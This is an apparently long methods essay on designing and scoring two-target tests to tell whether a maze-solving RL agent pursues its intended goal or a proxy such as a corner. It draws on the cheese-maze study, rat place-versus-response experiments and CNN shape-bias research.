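The most obvious problem is that one target may be closer than the other. Suppose a maze forks, with a yellow gem 8 steps down one branch and a red line 12 steps down the other. An optimal agent that values the two equally would always take the gem, because training discounts later rewards and the line is four steps farther away. Even a one-step difference would be enough. If the gem is nearer in 70 of 100 levels, this agent takes the gem 70% of the time without preferring gems to lines.

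One target may also lie on the way to the other. In a maze without loops, such levels have no decision square, so a program can find and remove these levels.

The agent may also habitually move in one direction, such as up and to the right. If the line is in the right-hand branch and the gem is in the left, a mouse with this habit will take the line, but it would take the gem if the two were swapped.

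A link between the goal's position and its distance from the proxy is harder to spot. If the cheese is on the left edge of the maze, at (0, 2), (0, 6) or (0, 10), its straight-line distance from the corner falls from 12.8 to 10.8 to 10 squares, while its distance from the start rises from 2 to 6 to 10. If the mouse takes the cheese most often at (0, 10), the reason might be that the cheese is closer to the corner, farther from the start, or higher in the picture. Adding a level with the cheese at (4, 2) would help, because that square is also 10 squares from the corner but only about 4.5 from the start.

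This link is weaker in random mazes. Among mazes with a decision square, Mini and colleagues found a correlation of −0.55 between the cheese's distance from the bottom left of the grid and its distance from the top-right square.

### The filter in the cheese study

Mini and colleagues dealt with some of these problems by discarding levels. They drew 10,000 levels without repeats and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the top-right 5×5 block.

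Excluding cheese in the 5×5 block also changes the mix of maze sizes. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25. All 3×3 and 5×5 mazes are excluded because they fit entirely inside the block, and a 7×7 maze has little room outside it. Large mazes are therefore overrepresented in the remaining levels and in any average over them. Only a large maze can have cheese far from the corner, so a distance effect may partly be an effect of maze size.

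The excluded block should match the region where the agent found the goal in training. The 5×5 rule suits the network with *n* = 5, but a network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 10×10 block would have found cheese in many of the places this rule still allows.

The filter doesn't make the cheese and the corner equally far from the decision square. Mini and colleagues used regression after the runs to account for the remaining differences. An experimenter who can still choose the levels should remove as much of the imbalance as possible beforehand, because regression has trouble separating influences that always change together.

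### Swapping objects and matching distances

If both targets are objects, the experimenter can build each level twice and swap the objects' positions in the second copy. An agent that chooses by object then goes to a different square in each copy, while an agent that chooses by position goes to the same square in both and so takes each object once.

Suppose an experimenter runs 100 such pairs. In 30 pairs the agent takes the gem both times, in 10 it takes the line both times, and in 60 it goes to the same square both times. The agent therefore chooses the gem in 60% of the 200 levels, since each of the last 60 pairs contributes one gem and one line. The evidence that it prefers gems comes from comparing the 30 pairs where it took the gem twice with the 10 where it took the line twice. The other 60 pairs suggest that position often decides the choice, which would be harder to see in 200 unpaired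 levels.

Random placement balances positions too, but only on average. With 100 levels and each object equally likely to be nearer, there is about a 6% chance that one of them will be nearer in 60 or more levels.

Swapping the targets is less useful if the agent nearly always takes the nearer one, because almost every pair of levels then ends in a tie. The next step is to match the path distances from the decision square to the two targets. The path before the decision square doesn't matter, because it adds the same number of steps to both. A program can sample levels from the training generator and keep those in which the two distances differ by at most a step or two, with each target nearer equally often. These levels still look like training levels, which is an advantage over designing them by hand.

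### Changing one distance at a time

Two targets can be the same path distance from an agent but different straight-line distances. An optimal agent would ignore the straight-line distance, but Mini and colleagues suspect that their network responds to both. Random mazes are poorly suited to separating the two effects because the distances are strongly correlated (0.886 in the cheese study, measured from the decision square to the cheese). An experimenter can edit the walls to change the path distance without changing the straight-line distance.

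In one such layout, a corridor runs from (0, 0) six squares right and six up to a fork at (6, 6). The corner branch goes four squares up and four right to the corner at (10, 10). The cheese branch goes four squares right and four down to the cheese at (10, 2). Each target is 8 steps from the fork along its branch and about 5.7 squares away in a straight line. One branch begins with a step up and the other with a step right, so a general habit of moving up and right does not determine the first step.

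The mouse might still prefer right to up. To balance this, the experimenter can reflect the maze across the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The start and the corner stay where they are, but the cheese branch now begins with a step up and the corner branch with a step right.

The table shows two edits to the cheese branch. The corner branch doesn't change.

| Version | Route from the fork to the cheese | Path distance | Straight-line distance | Cheese to corner, straight line |
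|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 right, 4 down | 8 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Longer path | 4 right, 2 down, 2 left, 2 down, 2 right | 12 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Shorter straight line | 4 right, 2 down, 2 left | 8 | 2.8 | 6.3 |

Lengthening the path changes only the number of steps, and Mini and colleagues published a comparison of this kind. Changing the straight-line distance is harder because the cheese or the fork has to move. In the last row, the cheese also ends up closer to the corner, so the experimenter would need more layouts to separate the effects of the two changes.

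Moving the mouse's start square changes its distances to the cheese and the corner without changing the walls. In the original layout, the route from the cheese to the corner is 16 steps long and passes through the fork. If the mouse starts on this route, its start square is the decision square. For example, if it starts at the bend on (10, 6), the cheese is 4 steps away and the corner is 12. Starting it elsewhere on the route gives every other division of the 16 steps.

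Moving the start along the corridor that leads to the fork has no such effect. The network receives the same image at the fork wherever the mouse began, and because it has no memory, it gives the same probabilities. An agent with memory could behave differently, so the experimenter would have to vary its starts along the corridor as well.

A T-shaped maze has a stem that forks into two arms of equal length, so targets at the ends of the arms are equally far from a start at the base of the stem. A cross-shaped maze adds a fourth arm, which can hold another object or serve as a second start. Both are easy to build, but in a Procgen image they would be mostly solid wall, unlike any training maze, so the experimenter should check that the agent reaches a lone target in each arm before the choice test.

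### When one target is a corner

The experimenter cannot swap the cheese with the top-right corner, but can run the same maze with and without the cheese and compare the mouse's first step at the decision square. Anything that stays the same, such as the walls, the corner and the mouse's habits, affects both runs.

If the network has no memory, the experimenter can measure its choice without running an episode. They place the mouse on the decision square and read off the policy's probabilities of stepping towards the cheese branch and towards the corner branch. The policy also gives some probability to stepping back or doing nothing, so they divide the cheese probability by the sum of the cheese and corner probabilities.

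Suppose this figure is 0.62 with the cheese and 0.35 without it. The odds of taking the cheese branch are 0.62 ÷ 0.38 = 1.63 with the cheese and 0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 0.54 without. The shift in log-odds, which is the difference between the natural logarithms of the odds, is

ln(1.63) − ln(0.54) = 0.49 + 0.62 = 1.11.

The cheese has about tripled the odds. In another maze the probabilities might be 0.62 with the cheese and 0.60 without, a shift of only 0.08 in log-odds. The mouse in that maze would mostly go down the cheese branch even if the branch were empty. An experimenter who recorded only the 0.62 would treat the two mazes as equal evidence of an interest in cheese.

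Log-odds are better than percentage points for this comparison because a probability near 1 has little room to rise. A shift of 1.11 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.35 to 0.62, but raises 0.90 only to about 0.965.

Looking at the first step also avoids a problem with arrivals. If the mouse takes the right step with a probability of 0.95 at every square, it walks 8 steps without a mistake in 66% of runs and 12 steps in 54%. A more distant target would lose arrivals even if the mouse wanted it just as much. (The mouse can correct a mistake, so the real loss would be smaller.)

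Mini and colleagues used a measure that allows for path length. They took the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to a square, so a path with 0.95 at every step scores 0.95 whatever its length. They calculated it for every open square in 100 mazes, once with no cheese in the maze and once with the cheese on that square. Even without cheese, the mouse tended towards some squares, with higher values for those close to the route from the start to the top-right corner.

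The comparison has two weaknesses. Every training maze contained cheese, so the network might behave oddly in a maze without any. The shift also measures only the network's attraction to the cheese, and doesn't separate its attraction to the corner from any general tendency to move up and right.

### Rats in a plus-maze

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1940s, because a rat that has learned to find food in a maze may have learned either where the food is or which way to turn. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, recounts how Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) compared the two in a maze shaped like a plus sign. The rats started from either of two opposite arms, and the food was in one of the other two. In the place task, the food stayed in one arm, so the rats had to turn left from one start and right from the other. In the response task, the food moved so that the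 same turn always led to it. The rats learned the place task much faster.

This experiment measured which rule was easier to learn. A later design is closer to a two-target test because both rules work in training. For example, the rat always starts in the south arm and finds food in the west arm, so it can reach the food by going to the same place or by turning left. In a probe trial, the experimenter starts it in the north arm. A rat that goes to the learned place turns right and enters the west arm, while a rat that repeats the learned turn enters the east arm.

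Accounts differ on who first trained rats this way. Goodman credits Blodgett and McCutchan, who moved the only visual landmark to the other side of the room and kept the rat's starting point the same. In the encyclopedia article *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Packard credits Tolman's group with the training and the opposite-arm probe.

The best-known version is by Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*. They gave rats four training trials a day for 14 days, always from the same start, with a single probe trial on Day 8, after 28 training trials, and another on Day 16, after 56. Control rats, injected with saline, went to the learned place on Day 8 and repeated the learned turn on Day 16. Packard (1999), in *Glutamate infused posttraining into the hippocampus or caudate-putamen*, used the same training schedule,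 and his control rats mostly made the same shift.

Other rats in the 1996 experiment received lidocaine, an anaesthetic, three minutes before each probe. The drug temporarily shut down either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, two brain regions involved in learning. Rats without a working caudate nucleus still went to the learned place on Day 16. Packard and McGaugh concluded that extended training leaves the memory of the place intact even when the turn controls behaviour. Similarly, a maze agent that goes to the corner may still be able to pursue the cheese.

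Asem and Holland (2013), in *Immediate Response Strategy and Shift to Place Strategy in Submerged T-Maze*, repeated the food experiment with 16 rats. On the first probe, after 8 or 16 training trials, 12 rats went to the learned place, but on the last, after 80 trials, 13 repeated the learned turn. They varied whether the food was in the east or west arm, and the rats' errors in training differed between the two sides. Even a symmetrical maze can therefore have a better and a worse side, so the experimenter should use both.

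Asem and Holland found the opposite order when they filled the same apparatus with water and had the rats swim to a hidden platform. After four training trials, 16 of 22 rats repeated the turn, but by the end of training 21 of 24 went to the place. Among the other influences Goodman lists, rooms with many visual landmarks favour place learning, while plain surroundings and stress favour the learned turn. The psychologist Frank Restle had concluded from the early experiments that rats are not by nature either place learners or turn learners. Likewise, a choice rate describes an agent at a certain stage of training in a certain kind of level.

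*A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the 1996 shift in a simulated reinforcement-learning agent. One component of the model learns how places connect, and the other learns which action to take in response to landmarks. The model gives more weight to the component with the smaller recent prediction errors. The place component is more reliable at first because the simulated rat explores the maze before finding any food. As training continues, the action component's errors shrink and it takes over, helped by a built-in bias towards the method that needs less computation.

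The plus-maze probe works directly for an agent that turns left or right relative to its own heading. The Procgen mouse instead moves up, right, down or left on the map. It reaches the west arm by going up and then left from the south, or down and then left from the north, so a habit of moving left would take it there from either start, just as a goal of reaching that arm would. To separate the habit from the goal, the experimenter has to start the mouse on the far side of the target, so that the habitual direction leads away from it. The top-right corner has no far side, so a test there needs a route that begins with a detour down or to the left.

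### How many levels

The number of levels depends on how small a preference the experimenter wants to detect. Let *p*₀ be the choice rate of an indifferent agent and *p*₁ the rate to be detected. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), the approximate number of independent levels is

*n* = [1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

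With *p*₀ = 50% and *p*₁ = 60%, the numerator is about 1.94 and the denominator is 0.01, which gives 194 levels.

| True choice rate | Levels needed to distinguish it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

An exact binomial test needs a few more. If visibility or blocked paths make an indifferent agent choose a target at a rate other than 50%, that rate is *p*₀ in the formula.

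Small samples can detect only strong preferences. With 16 rats, an exact two-sided test needs a split of at least 13 to 3 to reach *p* < 0.05. Asem and Holland's later result just meets this threshold (*p* = 0.02), but their earlier 12 to 4 split does not (*p* = 0.08). They report 0.028 for the earlier split, which is the probability of exactly 12 rats making that choice by chance. The probability of 12 or more is 0.038. If 80% of all rats preferred the place, a test with 16 rats would reach significance only about 60% of the time.

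For the cheese and the corner, a reasonable plan is to draw random mazes until 194 meet these conditions:

- The maze has a decision square, and the cheese lies outside the region where the agent found it in training.
- The paths from the decision square to the two targets differ by no more than two steps, and each target is nearer in about half the mazes.
- In half the mazes the cheese branch begins with a step up and the corner branch with a step right, and in the other half it is the other way round.

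The experimenter then runs one episode in each maze and repeats each first-step reading without the cheese. A reflected copy of a maze can help to fill the last condition if it replaces the original in the sample.

### Reruns, mirror images and edited copies

Running the same level many times is a poor substitute for more levels. Suppose an agent takes the cheese 95% of the time in half of all mazes and 25% of the time in the other half, so its overall choice rate is 60%. An experimenter runs 20 mazes 50 times each. The result depends mostly on how many of the 20 mazes happen to be of the first kind, so the correct 95% interval is about 45% to 75%, about as wide as 38 or 39 independent episodes would give. Treating all 1,000 episodes as independent would wrongly narrow the interval to about 57% to 63%.

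In general, running each level *m* times multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, compared with running the same number of episodes in separate levels, where *ρ* is the correlation between two runs of the same level. In the example, *ρ* is about 0.51, so the variance is 26 times as large. If the agent always does the same thing in a given level, *ρ* is 1 and the reruns add nothing. Otherwise, reruns help to estimate the agent's probabilities in that one level, but the experimenter can read those directly if the network has no memory.

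Two copies of a level with the objects exchanged aren't independent either. The experimenter should count each pair as one observation, scored 1 if the agent takes the gem both times, 0 if it takes the line both times, and ½ otherwise. Pairing can improve precision. In the example with 30, 10 and 60 pairs, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 200 unrelated levels at the same choice rate.

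Mirror images can also produce levels unlike any in training. Flipping a cheese maze from left to right moves the start to the bottom right and the old top-right corner to the top left. If the mouse then fails, it may have lost its skill, like the agent that got stuck when Shah and colleagues turned its observations upside down. Reflecting the maze across the diagonal between the start and the corner is safer because both stay in place. The experimenter should move the walls and objects and redraw the level, because reflecting the finished image would also reflect the pictures of the mouse and the cheese.

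Editing walls can have side effects too. In a maze without loops, opening a wall between two corridors creates a second route, so the experimenter has to close a square elsewhere and recalculate both paths. An edit near the corner can change the proxy itself. Mini and colleagues found that opening a path to the extreme top right made their network more likely to head that way. Experimenters can also easily keep adjusting a maze until the mouse does something striking, so they should fix the editing rule before running the agent and report every maze it produces.

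## Scoring each episode and correcting for accidental contact

An episode leaves a record of the squares the mouse visited. The experimenter needs a rule for deciding from that record which target the mouse chose, and different rules can give different answers for the same mouse in the same maze.

### Three readings of a choice

First-contact scoring credits the target that the mouse touches first, and final scoring credits the one it eventually reaches. The third method uses the policy's probabilities, at the decision square, of stepping towards each target, regardless of which target the mouse then reaches.

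First-contact and final scoring give the same result when touching either target ends the episode, as in the simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek. In the original maze, the results differ if the mouse visits the corner and later wanders onto the cheese.

The experimenter also has to define what counts as reaching the corner. Mini and colleagues show a maze in which the mouse heads for the top-right region but stops short of the corner. This run counts as "neither" if the mouse must reach the exact corner square, but as "corner" if any square in the top-right 5×5 block is enough. Since a block is easier to hit than the single square with the cheese, the experimenter should choose the definition before running the agent.

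Final scoring also reflects how well the agent navigates, not only what it prefers. Suppose the mouse takes the correct step with a probability of 98% at every square and never recovers from a mistake. It completes a 10-step path in 0.98¹⁰ = 82% of runs and a 30-step path in 0.98³⁰ = 55%. If the cheese is 10 steps from the fork, the corner is 30 steps from it, and the mouse sets out for each in half the runs, then 41% of runs end at the cheese, 27% at the corner and 32% at neither. The cheese accounts for 60% of the arrivals, although the mouse has no preference. First-contact scoring has the same bias when one path is longer, which is another reason to match the path distances.

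The first-step reading avoids this bias. Peli Grietzer, one of Mini's co-authors, says in a forum post on the statistics of the cheese network that the team used it for this reason when they edited mazes by hand. For their large regression they counted captures instead, because collecting the action probabilities would have taken much more work. The 71.4% cheese rate comes from those counts. They suspect that the action probabilities would have shown the influence of straight-line distance more clearly.

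However, the mouse might step towards the cheese and then turn back, so the experimenter can't tell from the probabilities at the decision square whether it pursues the same target throughout the maze. First contact is therefore the better main score, and the first step can serve as a check when the experimenter has access to the policy.

### Normalized path probability

Mini and colleagues call their geometric mean of the step probabilities along a direct path the normalized path probability. For a path of *t* steps, it is

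*P* = [π(*a*₁|*s*₁) × π(*a*₂|*s*₂) × … × π(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ)]^(1/*t*),

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* on square *s*. The 10-step and 30-step paths above both score 0.98, so the measure removes the penalty for length.

The normalized probability is less suitable for measuring the choice, because it averages the turn at the fork with all the routine steps. Suppose the mouse has only a 10% chance of turning towards the cheese at the fork but a 98% chance of taking the correct step everywhere else. A 10-step path to the cheese then scores 0.78 and a 30-step path scores 0.91, although the mouse is equally reluctant to turn in both mazes. An experimenter can report the probability of the turn separately and use the normalized probability only for the rest of the path.

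Small differences in score can also matter. Mini and colleagues altered the network's internal activations to send the mouse to squares they chose. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they altered one channel and 0.695 when they altered eleven. At those rates per step, the chance of taking ten steps without a mistake doubles from 1.3% to 2.6%.

### The invisible object

An agent can touch one target while heading for the other, and first-contact scoring then records the wrong choice. To measure how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek used mazes containing a yellow line and an invisible object, which the agent could not have been aiming at. They found a 20% rate of accidental contact, so they treat a choice rate of 80% as full preference.

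The same baseline can correct rates below 80%. Let *p* be the share of runs in which the agent aims at the gem, and *b* the probability that it touches the other object first by accident. The agent touches the gem first if it aims at the gem and has no accident, or if it aims at the line and has one. The observed rate *r* is therefore

*r* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*b* = *b* + (1 − 2*b*)*p*,

which gives

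*p* = (*r* − *b*) ÷ (1 − 2*b*).

With *b* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.7, *p* = 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83, so the agent aims at the gem in 83% of runs, although it touches the gem first in only 70%. The table shows how much *p* depends on *b*.

| Observed rate | Aimed at the gem if *b* = 10% | If *b* = 20% | If *b* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 63% | 67% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 83% | 100% |
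| 80% | 88% | 100% | impossible |
| 90% | 100% | impossible | impossible |

The correction also widens the margin of error, by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 2*b*), or 1.67 when *b* is 20%. With 1,000 levels, an observed rate of 70% has a 95% margin of about 2.8 percentage points, and the corrected rate of 83% has a margin of about 4.7 points, even if the experimenter knows *b* exactly. If *b* were 50%, the experimenter could learn nothing about the agent's aim from first contact.

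The formula assumes that accidents are equally likely in both directions. This may be false if one object tends to lie in a more central part of the maze. Suppose the agent touches the line by accident on 30% of its trips to the gem, but touches the gem on only 10% of its trips to the line. An indifferent agent then touches the gem first in 40% of runs, not 50%. The experimenter can allow for this by measuring both accident rates, hiding each object in turn:

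*p* = (*r* − *b*₁) ÷ (1 − *b*₁ − *b*₂),

where *b*₁ is the rate of touching the gem by accident and *b*₂ the rate of touching the line. An observed rate of 70% now means that the agent aimed at the gem every time.

Another assumption is that the agent picks its target without regard to distance. An object on the shortest path to another is always the nearer one, so an agent that walks straight to the nearest object never touches the other one on the way. An agent that weighs distance as well as colour will have fewer accidents than the invisible-object test suggests, and correcting with 20% would overstate its preference.

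The formula also assumes that every run has a target and ends at one, and that the agent bumps into a visible object as often as into an invisible one.

### Choice rates above 80%

If *b* is 20%, an observed rate of 90% gives an impossible *p* of 117%, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The agent may be steering around the other object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found rates above 80% when agents trained on a red line chose between a red line and a blue or green one. They suggest the agents may have perceived the other line as a wall. An agent that never steps on the other object makes no accidental contact with it, so its choice rate can reach 100%.

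Chance can raise an agent's score slightly above its true rate. With 1,000 levels, an agent whose true rate is 80% will score above 82.5% about 2% of the time, so among 100 such agents, two or three will probably score that high.

Avoidance also makes lower rates ambiguous. An agent with a rate of 80% may aim at the red line every time and bump into the blue one in a fifth of runs, or it may aim at the red line in 80% of runs and never touch the blue one by accident. To tell which, the experimenter can select levels where the blue line lies on every shortest path to the red one. The simplified mazes have no dead ends, so there is always a way around. An agent that disregards the blue line will walk straight over it, so one that takes the detour is avoiding it.

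### Reporting competence beside preference

A choice rate of 50% can come from a skilled agent with no preference or from an agent that moves at random. Episode length distinguishes the two, since in the simplified maze the skilled agent takes about 4 steps and the random one about 96. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore plot each agent as a point, with choice rate on one axis and mean episode length on the other.

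Episode length can also help explain a weak preference. Suppose an agent aims at the gem whenever it navigates properly but wanders at random in 20% of runs, when it is equally likely to touch either object first. With *b* = 20%, its choice rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74%, which the formula would convert into a preference of 90%. Its mean episode length would be about 22 steps, a sign that some runs were not choices.

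Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that the mean can be misleading. An agent that is fully capable in most levels but gets stuck in the rest could average 200 steps with a median of 4. They rarely saw this, but reporting the median and the share of runs that timed out would reveal it.

### Episodes that reach neither target

A choice rate usually leaves out the runs that reach neither target. If a mouse reaches the cheese in 30 of 100 runs, the corner in 10 and neither in 60, its choice rate is 30 ÷ 40 = 75%. A mouse that reaches the cheese in 75 runs and the corner in 25 has the same rate, but the evidence about it is much better. The first mouse could have been aiming for the cheese in anywhere from 30% to 90% of its runs, depending on where it was heading in the 60 that reached neither target.

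Dropping these runs doesn't bias the estimate if the mouse fails equally often on the way to either target. Agent C from the earlier examples would not meet this condition if it set out for the cheese in 75% of runs but often got lost on the way. Dropping its "neither" runs would then put its cheese rate at 30 ÷ (30 + 25) = 55%, making a strong preference look weak.

Keeping the runs that reach neither target in the denominator is also only a partial solution. A rate of cheese captures over all runs, like the one Mini and colleagues report, treats a mouse that got lost the same as one that went to the corner. It is safest to publish the number of runs that reached the cheese, the number that reached the corner, and the number that reached neither.

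### The denominator in cue-conflict images

Research on image recognition shows how much the denominator matters. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a standard type of image classifier, on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The network's answer to that picture shows whether it went by shape ("cat") or texture ("elephant").

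The researchers made 1,280 such images from 16 categories and excluded those where shape and texture came from the same category. Their metric, which later work calls shape bias, is

shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

People scored 95.9%. Among the networks, AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. The calculation excludes answers that match neither category, such as "bicycle" for the cat with elephant skin.

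All four networks had recognised the source images separately, which is equivalent to passing single-target tests. But Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the combined images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. They plotted the share of answers that matched either category beside the main result, so readers could see how many answers the ratio left out.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the separate rates. In four networks with standard training, 32% to 42% of answers matched neither category. They also trained ResNet-50 on images altered in various ways. The "neither" column below is calculated from their figures.

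| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| Some images rotated | 10.8% | 45.1% | 44.1% | 19.4% |
| Some images passed through an edge filter | 12.8% | 38.9% | 48.3% | 24.8% |
| Several changes combined, with longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% |

With rotated images, the network matched both shape and texture less often, but the ratio hardly changed. With the edge filter, shape bias rose by 5.3 percentage points, mostly because texture answers became rarer. If texture answers had stayed at 48.4%, shape bias would have risen only to 20.9%. The last network, by contrast, gave far more shape answers.

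The metric was still in use in 2025, for example in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) objects that a network that gives 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one that gives 80% and 20%.

They also criticise restricting a network's answers to a preselected set of labels. If a network's first answer is "rabbit" but rabbit is not on the list, its second answer, "cat", counts as a shape answer. When all labels were allowed, ImageNet-trained CNNs matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. When only the preselected labels were allowed, they matched the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Shape bias calculated from these averages rises from 16% to 40% without any change in the networks. In a maze, assigning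 each unfinished run to the target nearest the mouse would have a similar effect.

Kim and colleagues propose reporting sensitivity to shape and to texture separately. For each image, they find the rank of the correct label among all the network's answers, then average the reciprocals of these ranks across images, so first place counts as 1 and second as ½. They also use images that show only a shape or only a texture, instead of images that combine the two. These scores measure what a network can recognise, but not which cue it would follow if both were present. Agents A and B in the earlier example would score almost alike on such a test, although one usually takes the cheese and the other the corner.

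### Suppressing one cue at a time

An agent can also select a target because it takes up more space. In the cue-conflict images, the texture fills the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised shape bias, even though the shapes were unchanged.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make the same criticism of the background and add that the textures also contain colour and pieces of outline. They also argue that when cues conflict, a network may choose the more conspicuous one without relying on it in ordinary images. They therefore weakened one cue at a time, rather than making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. To suppress texture, they smoothed the image. To suppress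 shape, they cut it into a grid of patches and shuffled them. A coarse grid destroys the overall outline, while a finer one also breaks up the parts.

| Cue suppressed | Accuracy kept by people | Accuracy kept by a standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 98% | 80% |
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, not texture. This doesn't contradict the cue-conflict result, because a network can follow texture when the two cues disagree and still manage without much texture when they agree.

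The comparison between cues is also uneven. The researchers found that smoothing at nearly the same setting left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffling left about 18% of the shape. Some of the gap between 80% and 28% may therefore come from the difference in how strongly each cue was suppressed. They also acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial edges between patches. In the maze, an experimenter can remove the cheese completely, so the proxy-only condition has no partly suppressed target.

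## Measuring how strong the preference is and how it changes with distance

A choice rate holds only for levels like those tested. A mouse that takes the cheese in 80% of mazes where the cheese and the corner are equally far away might take it in 95% when the cheese is ten steps nearer, and in 17% when it is twenty steps farther. To predict such rates, or to compare two agents that ran in different levels, the experimenter needs a model of how the choice changes with distance.

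### The logistic choice model

Let *x* be the number of extra steps to the intended goal, which is the path distance from the decision square to the cheese minus the path distance to the corner. If the cheese is 12 steps away and the corner is 8, *x* is 4. If the cheese is nearer, *x* is negative.

The choice rate can't fall by a fixed number of percentage points per step, because it would eventually drop below zero. Log-odds have no such floor. They are 0 at a rate of 50%, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%. The logistic choice model therefore assumes that each extra step changes the log-odds by the same amount:

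ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *α* + *βx*,

where *p* is the probability that the agent takes the cheese, *α* is its preference at equal distance, and *β* is the slope per extra step. The experimenter records *x* and the outcome for each maze, and a computer finds the *α* and *β* that make the recorded outcomes most probable. This procedure is called logistic regression.

The mouse in the opening example has *α* = ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 1.386 and *β* = −0.15.

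| Extra steps to the cheese | Log-odds | Choice rate for the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2.89 | 95% |
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 65% |
| 10 | −0.11 | 47% |
| 15 | −0.86 | 30% |
| 20 | −1.61 | 17% |

The rate crosses 50% where *α* + *βx* = 0, so the indifference distance is −*α* ÷ *β* = 1.386 ÷ 0.15, or about 9 steps.

An experimenter should report both the preference at equal distance and the indifference distance, because the two can rank agents differently. Suppose a second mouse takes the cheese in only 60% of mazes at equal distance, but its slope is −0.03. Its indifference distance is then 0.405 ÷ 0.03 = 13.5 steps. This mouse has a weaker preference than the first at equal distance, but a longer indifference distance, because distance has little effect on its choices.

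Levels that measure the preference at equal distance well give a poor estimate of the slope. If the experimenter runs the first mouse in 200 mazes with *x* spread evenly from −2 to 2, the 95% interval for the rate at equal distance is about 74% to 85%. The interval for the slope is about −0.40 to +0.10, so the experimenter couldn't tell whether distance matters. With 40 mazes each at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 extra steps, the slope's interval narrows to −0.20 to −0.10, and the indifference distance is estimated at about 7 to 11 steps, but the interval for the rate at equal distance widens to 69% to 88%.

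Measuring a strong preference requires an even wider range of distances. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent trained in a version of Heist where it had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it could reach a gem. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, where it could go straight to any of the four objects, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. That rate corresponds to log-odds of 2.59, so with a slope of −0.15 per step, the blue key would have to be about 17 steps farther away than the other objects before the rate fell to 50%. If the arms of the maze are shorter than that, the experimenter can only find the 50% point by extrapolating.

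### What a discounting agent would do

The simplest explanation for a distance effect is discounting. Suppose an agent assigns a fixed value *V*₁ to the cheese and *V*₂ to the corner, and multiplies each by a discount factor *γ* for every step it has to take. If the cheese is *a* steps from the decision square and the corner is *b* steps from it, the agent compares *γ*ᵃ*V*₁ with *γ*ᵇ*V*₂. It takes the cheese whenever

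*a* − *b* < ln(*V*₁ ÷ *V*₂) ÷ ln(1 ÷ *γ*).

The right-hand side is the agent's indifference distance. At that distance, an agent that always takes the better option would switch from always choosing the cheese to never choosing it. If the agent instead chooses each target with probability proportional to the target's discounted value raised to the power *k*, the result is the logistic choice model, with *α* = *k* ln(*V*₁ ÷ *V*₂) and *β* = *k* ln *γ*.

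With a discount factor of 0.999, as in the keys-and-chests experiments, an indifference distance of 9 steps means that the cheese is worth less than 1% more than the corner. If the cheese were worth twice as much as the corner, the indifference distance would be 693 steps, longer than any route in a 25×25 maze. So if an agent with this discount factor switches targets when the difference in distance changes by only a few steps, either it values them almost equally or something other than discounting makes it sensitive to distance.

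The kind of distance that affects the choice is a better test because it doesn't depend on the discount factor. For an agent with two fixed values, only path distances should matter. Moving the cheese closer in a straight line without shortening the route to it shouldn't change the agent's choice, and neither should the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner.

### The regression on the cheese maze

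Mini and colleagues tested these predictions on the *n* = 5 network, using the 5,239 mazes that remained after filtering. The researchers considered eleven features of each maze. Ten were distances, because they took five pairs of landmarks and measured each pair both along the path and in a straight line:

- the cheese and the decision square
- the cheese and the top-right square
- the cheese and the top-right 5×5 block
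- the decision square and the top-right square
- the decision square and the top-right 5×5 block

The eleventh feature was the straight-line distance of the cheese from the bottom left of the grid.

They used L1-regularized logistic regression, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This pulls weak coefficients towards zero and often sets them to exactly zero. They fitted the regression on 80% of the mazes and predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in the other 20%, repeating this with different random splits. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often.

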